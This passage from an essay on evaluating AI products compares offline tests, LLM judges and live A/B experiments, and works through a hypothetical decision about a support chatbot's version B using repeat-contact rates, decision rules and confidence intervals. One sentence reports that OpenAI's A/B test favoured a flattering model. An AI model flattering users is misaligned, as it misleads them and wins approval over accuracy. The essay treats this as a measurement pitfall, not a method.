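A team that reads 100 conversations can still miss rare failures. Failure counts also don't measure severity, and one wrong refund may matter more than ten clumsy greetings.

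### Tests or live experiments?

Some practitioners treat these tests, often called evals, as central to product work. Lenny's Newsletter, introducing an interview with Husain and his co-teacher Shreya Shankar, calls evals the most important new skill for people who build AI products. *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* recommends writing the tests before building a system to pass them, but warns that automated judges can't make up for not reading outputs and customer feedback. hamel.dev generally advises against writing tests first, because nobody can foresee all the ways a language model will fail.

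Others think the tests get too much credit. In *Eval Theatre*, Steve (2026) describes Aishwarya Naresh Reganti and Kiriti Badam, who have shipped more than fifty AI products for businesses, as "noticeably less enthusiastic" about them. An O'Reilly article argues that real users will always ask things the test writers didn't expect, such as whether they can return an item after the dog chewed the box. A product that handles 5,000 conversations a day and succeeds in 95% of them still fails 250 times a day.

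Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that the company's teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to stop a secondary measure, such as crash rate or session length, from getting worse. Offline tests had not flagged any of those problems. The share may be different for a chatbot, since a music service also tests many changes unrelated to AI-written text.

Simulated users don't fully solve this problem. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* used language models to predict the results of A/B tests by the website Upworthy. The predictions recovered the real effect, but only with certain methods and after calibration on human data. Nobody can check beforehand whether the necessary conditions hold for a new change. They become less plausible the more the change differs from past ones, so simulation is least reliable for the unusual changes where it would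 be most useful.

Live experiments also miss things. OpenAI's A/B test favoured the flattering model, and a company with 300 customers can't detect a small effect. In April 2026, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, Anthropic released an instruction that made Claude Code's answers shorter. When it investigated users' complaints, it needed a broader set of offline tests to identify this instruction as one of the causes. One of those tests showed a 3% drop.

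The two sides recommend many of the same methods. hamel.dev suggests following product metrics such as churn (the rate at which customers leave), and the O'Reilly article starts with stored examples. Spotify distinguishes between verifying that outputs meet a standard and validating that users respond as hoped, and the two can conflict. If a version fails a test for a known, serious fault, the team shouldn't release it even if live results are good, because the fault may be too rare for an A/B test to detect. If a version passes every offline test but leaves users worse off, the team should keep the old version and change the tests.

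### Safeguards against a biased decision

The team should keep at least one measure out of training. If the support company trains its next version on drafts that staff sent unedited, a rise in unedited drafts will no longer be independent evidence of quality. The company could then use repeat contacts as a separate check.

The team should also write down the decision rule before it sees the results. Otherwise, managers can cite whichever measure favors the version they already prefer, such as the staff's votes for B or the repeat contacts for A. Writing the rule first is hard because reading outputs changes people's idea of what a good one is, so the team can read the results of a small pilot before it writes the rule and runs the main test. If reviewers discover a serious new fault during the main test, they should stop the release even if the rule would allow it, and record that they departed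 from the rule.

Proxies also need regular checks, including short-term signals that stand in for long-term outcomes. Spotify recommends running the LLM judge on data from finished A/B tests to see whether the versions it rated higher also did better with users. If the judge rated the winner higher in 10 of 12 experiments, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since random guessing would do that well only 2% of the time. Keeping a frozen version in the comparison helps prevent users' rising standards from distorting the results. Tests that every version passes can run less often or be retired.

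### Should the support company release version B?

With 2,000 messages per version, the rise in repeat contacts from 21% to 24% has a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 5.6 points, so it is probably real. The decision depends on the rule:

| Decision rule | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, in percentage points | Release B | The 7-point gain outweighs the 3-point loss |
| Staff time, at six minutes per repeat contact | Keep A | B costs 40 extra minutes per 1,000 messages |
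| Unedited drafts, with a 2-point guardrail on repeat contacts | Keep A | The rise could be as large as 5.6 points |
| Expert veto | Depends on what the reviewers read | The drafts look good, but the customers' next messages may reveal a fault |

The equal-weight score is the least convincing of these, because nobody has decided that an edit is as bad as a repeat contact. The company should keep A for now and find out why more customers are writing back.

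Extending the same test might not help much. Another 2,000 messages per version would narrow the margin of error from 2.6 to 1.8 points. If a repeat contact counts as much as five edits, B is worth releasing only if the true rise in repeat contacts is below 1.4 points. On the current data alone, the chance of that is about 11%, so more messages would probably confirm the decision not to release B. If a repeat contact counts as much as 2.5 edits, the threshold is 2.8 points, and more data could easily change the decision.

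Reading the repeat contacts would take less work, and it could show how to improve B. A had 420 and B had 480. Someone could read 100 from each, without knowing which version wrote the original reply, and note why the customer wrote again. At three minutes each, that would take ten hours.

Suppose the reader finds that the original reply left out a necessary step in 20 of the cases from A and 35 of those from B. Scaled up to all the repeat contacts, that is about 84 cases for A and 168 for B, and the difference of 84 is larger than the rise of 60. This would suggest that the staff trusted B's smooth drafts and stopped noticing missing steps. The samples are small, though, so the 95% interval for the 15-point gap is wide, from about 3 to 27 points.

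If the reader finds no such fault, customers who would have given up under A may be writing back because B is friendlier. To test that, the company would have to ask customers who did not write back whether their problem was solved.

The company should also look at different kinds of message separately. Suppose 1,400 of each version's 2,000 messages are simple questions and 600 are technical ones:

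| Customers who write back | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 15% | 15% |
| Technical questions | 35% | 45% |
| All messages | 21% | 24% |

The company might then use B only for simple questions. Even there, the margin of error is about 2.6 points either way, so B would need a longer test to pass the 2-point guardrail. The company should choose both the groups and its main measure in advance to avoid false positives.

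If missing steps are the problem, the company can instruct B to include every step from the relevant help page and add a test that checks for them. It can then compare the repaired version with A, using the same guardrail. If the repair brings repeat contacts back to 21%, the repaired version would have an 80% chance of passing with about 5,100 messages per version. At 2,000 messages a week, split evenly between the versions, collecting them would take just over five weeks.
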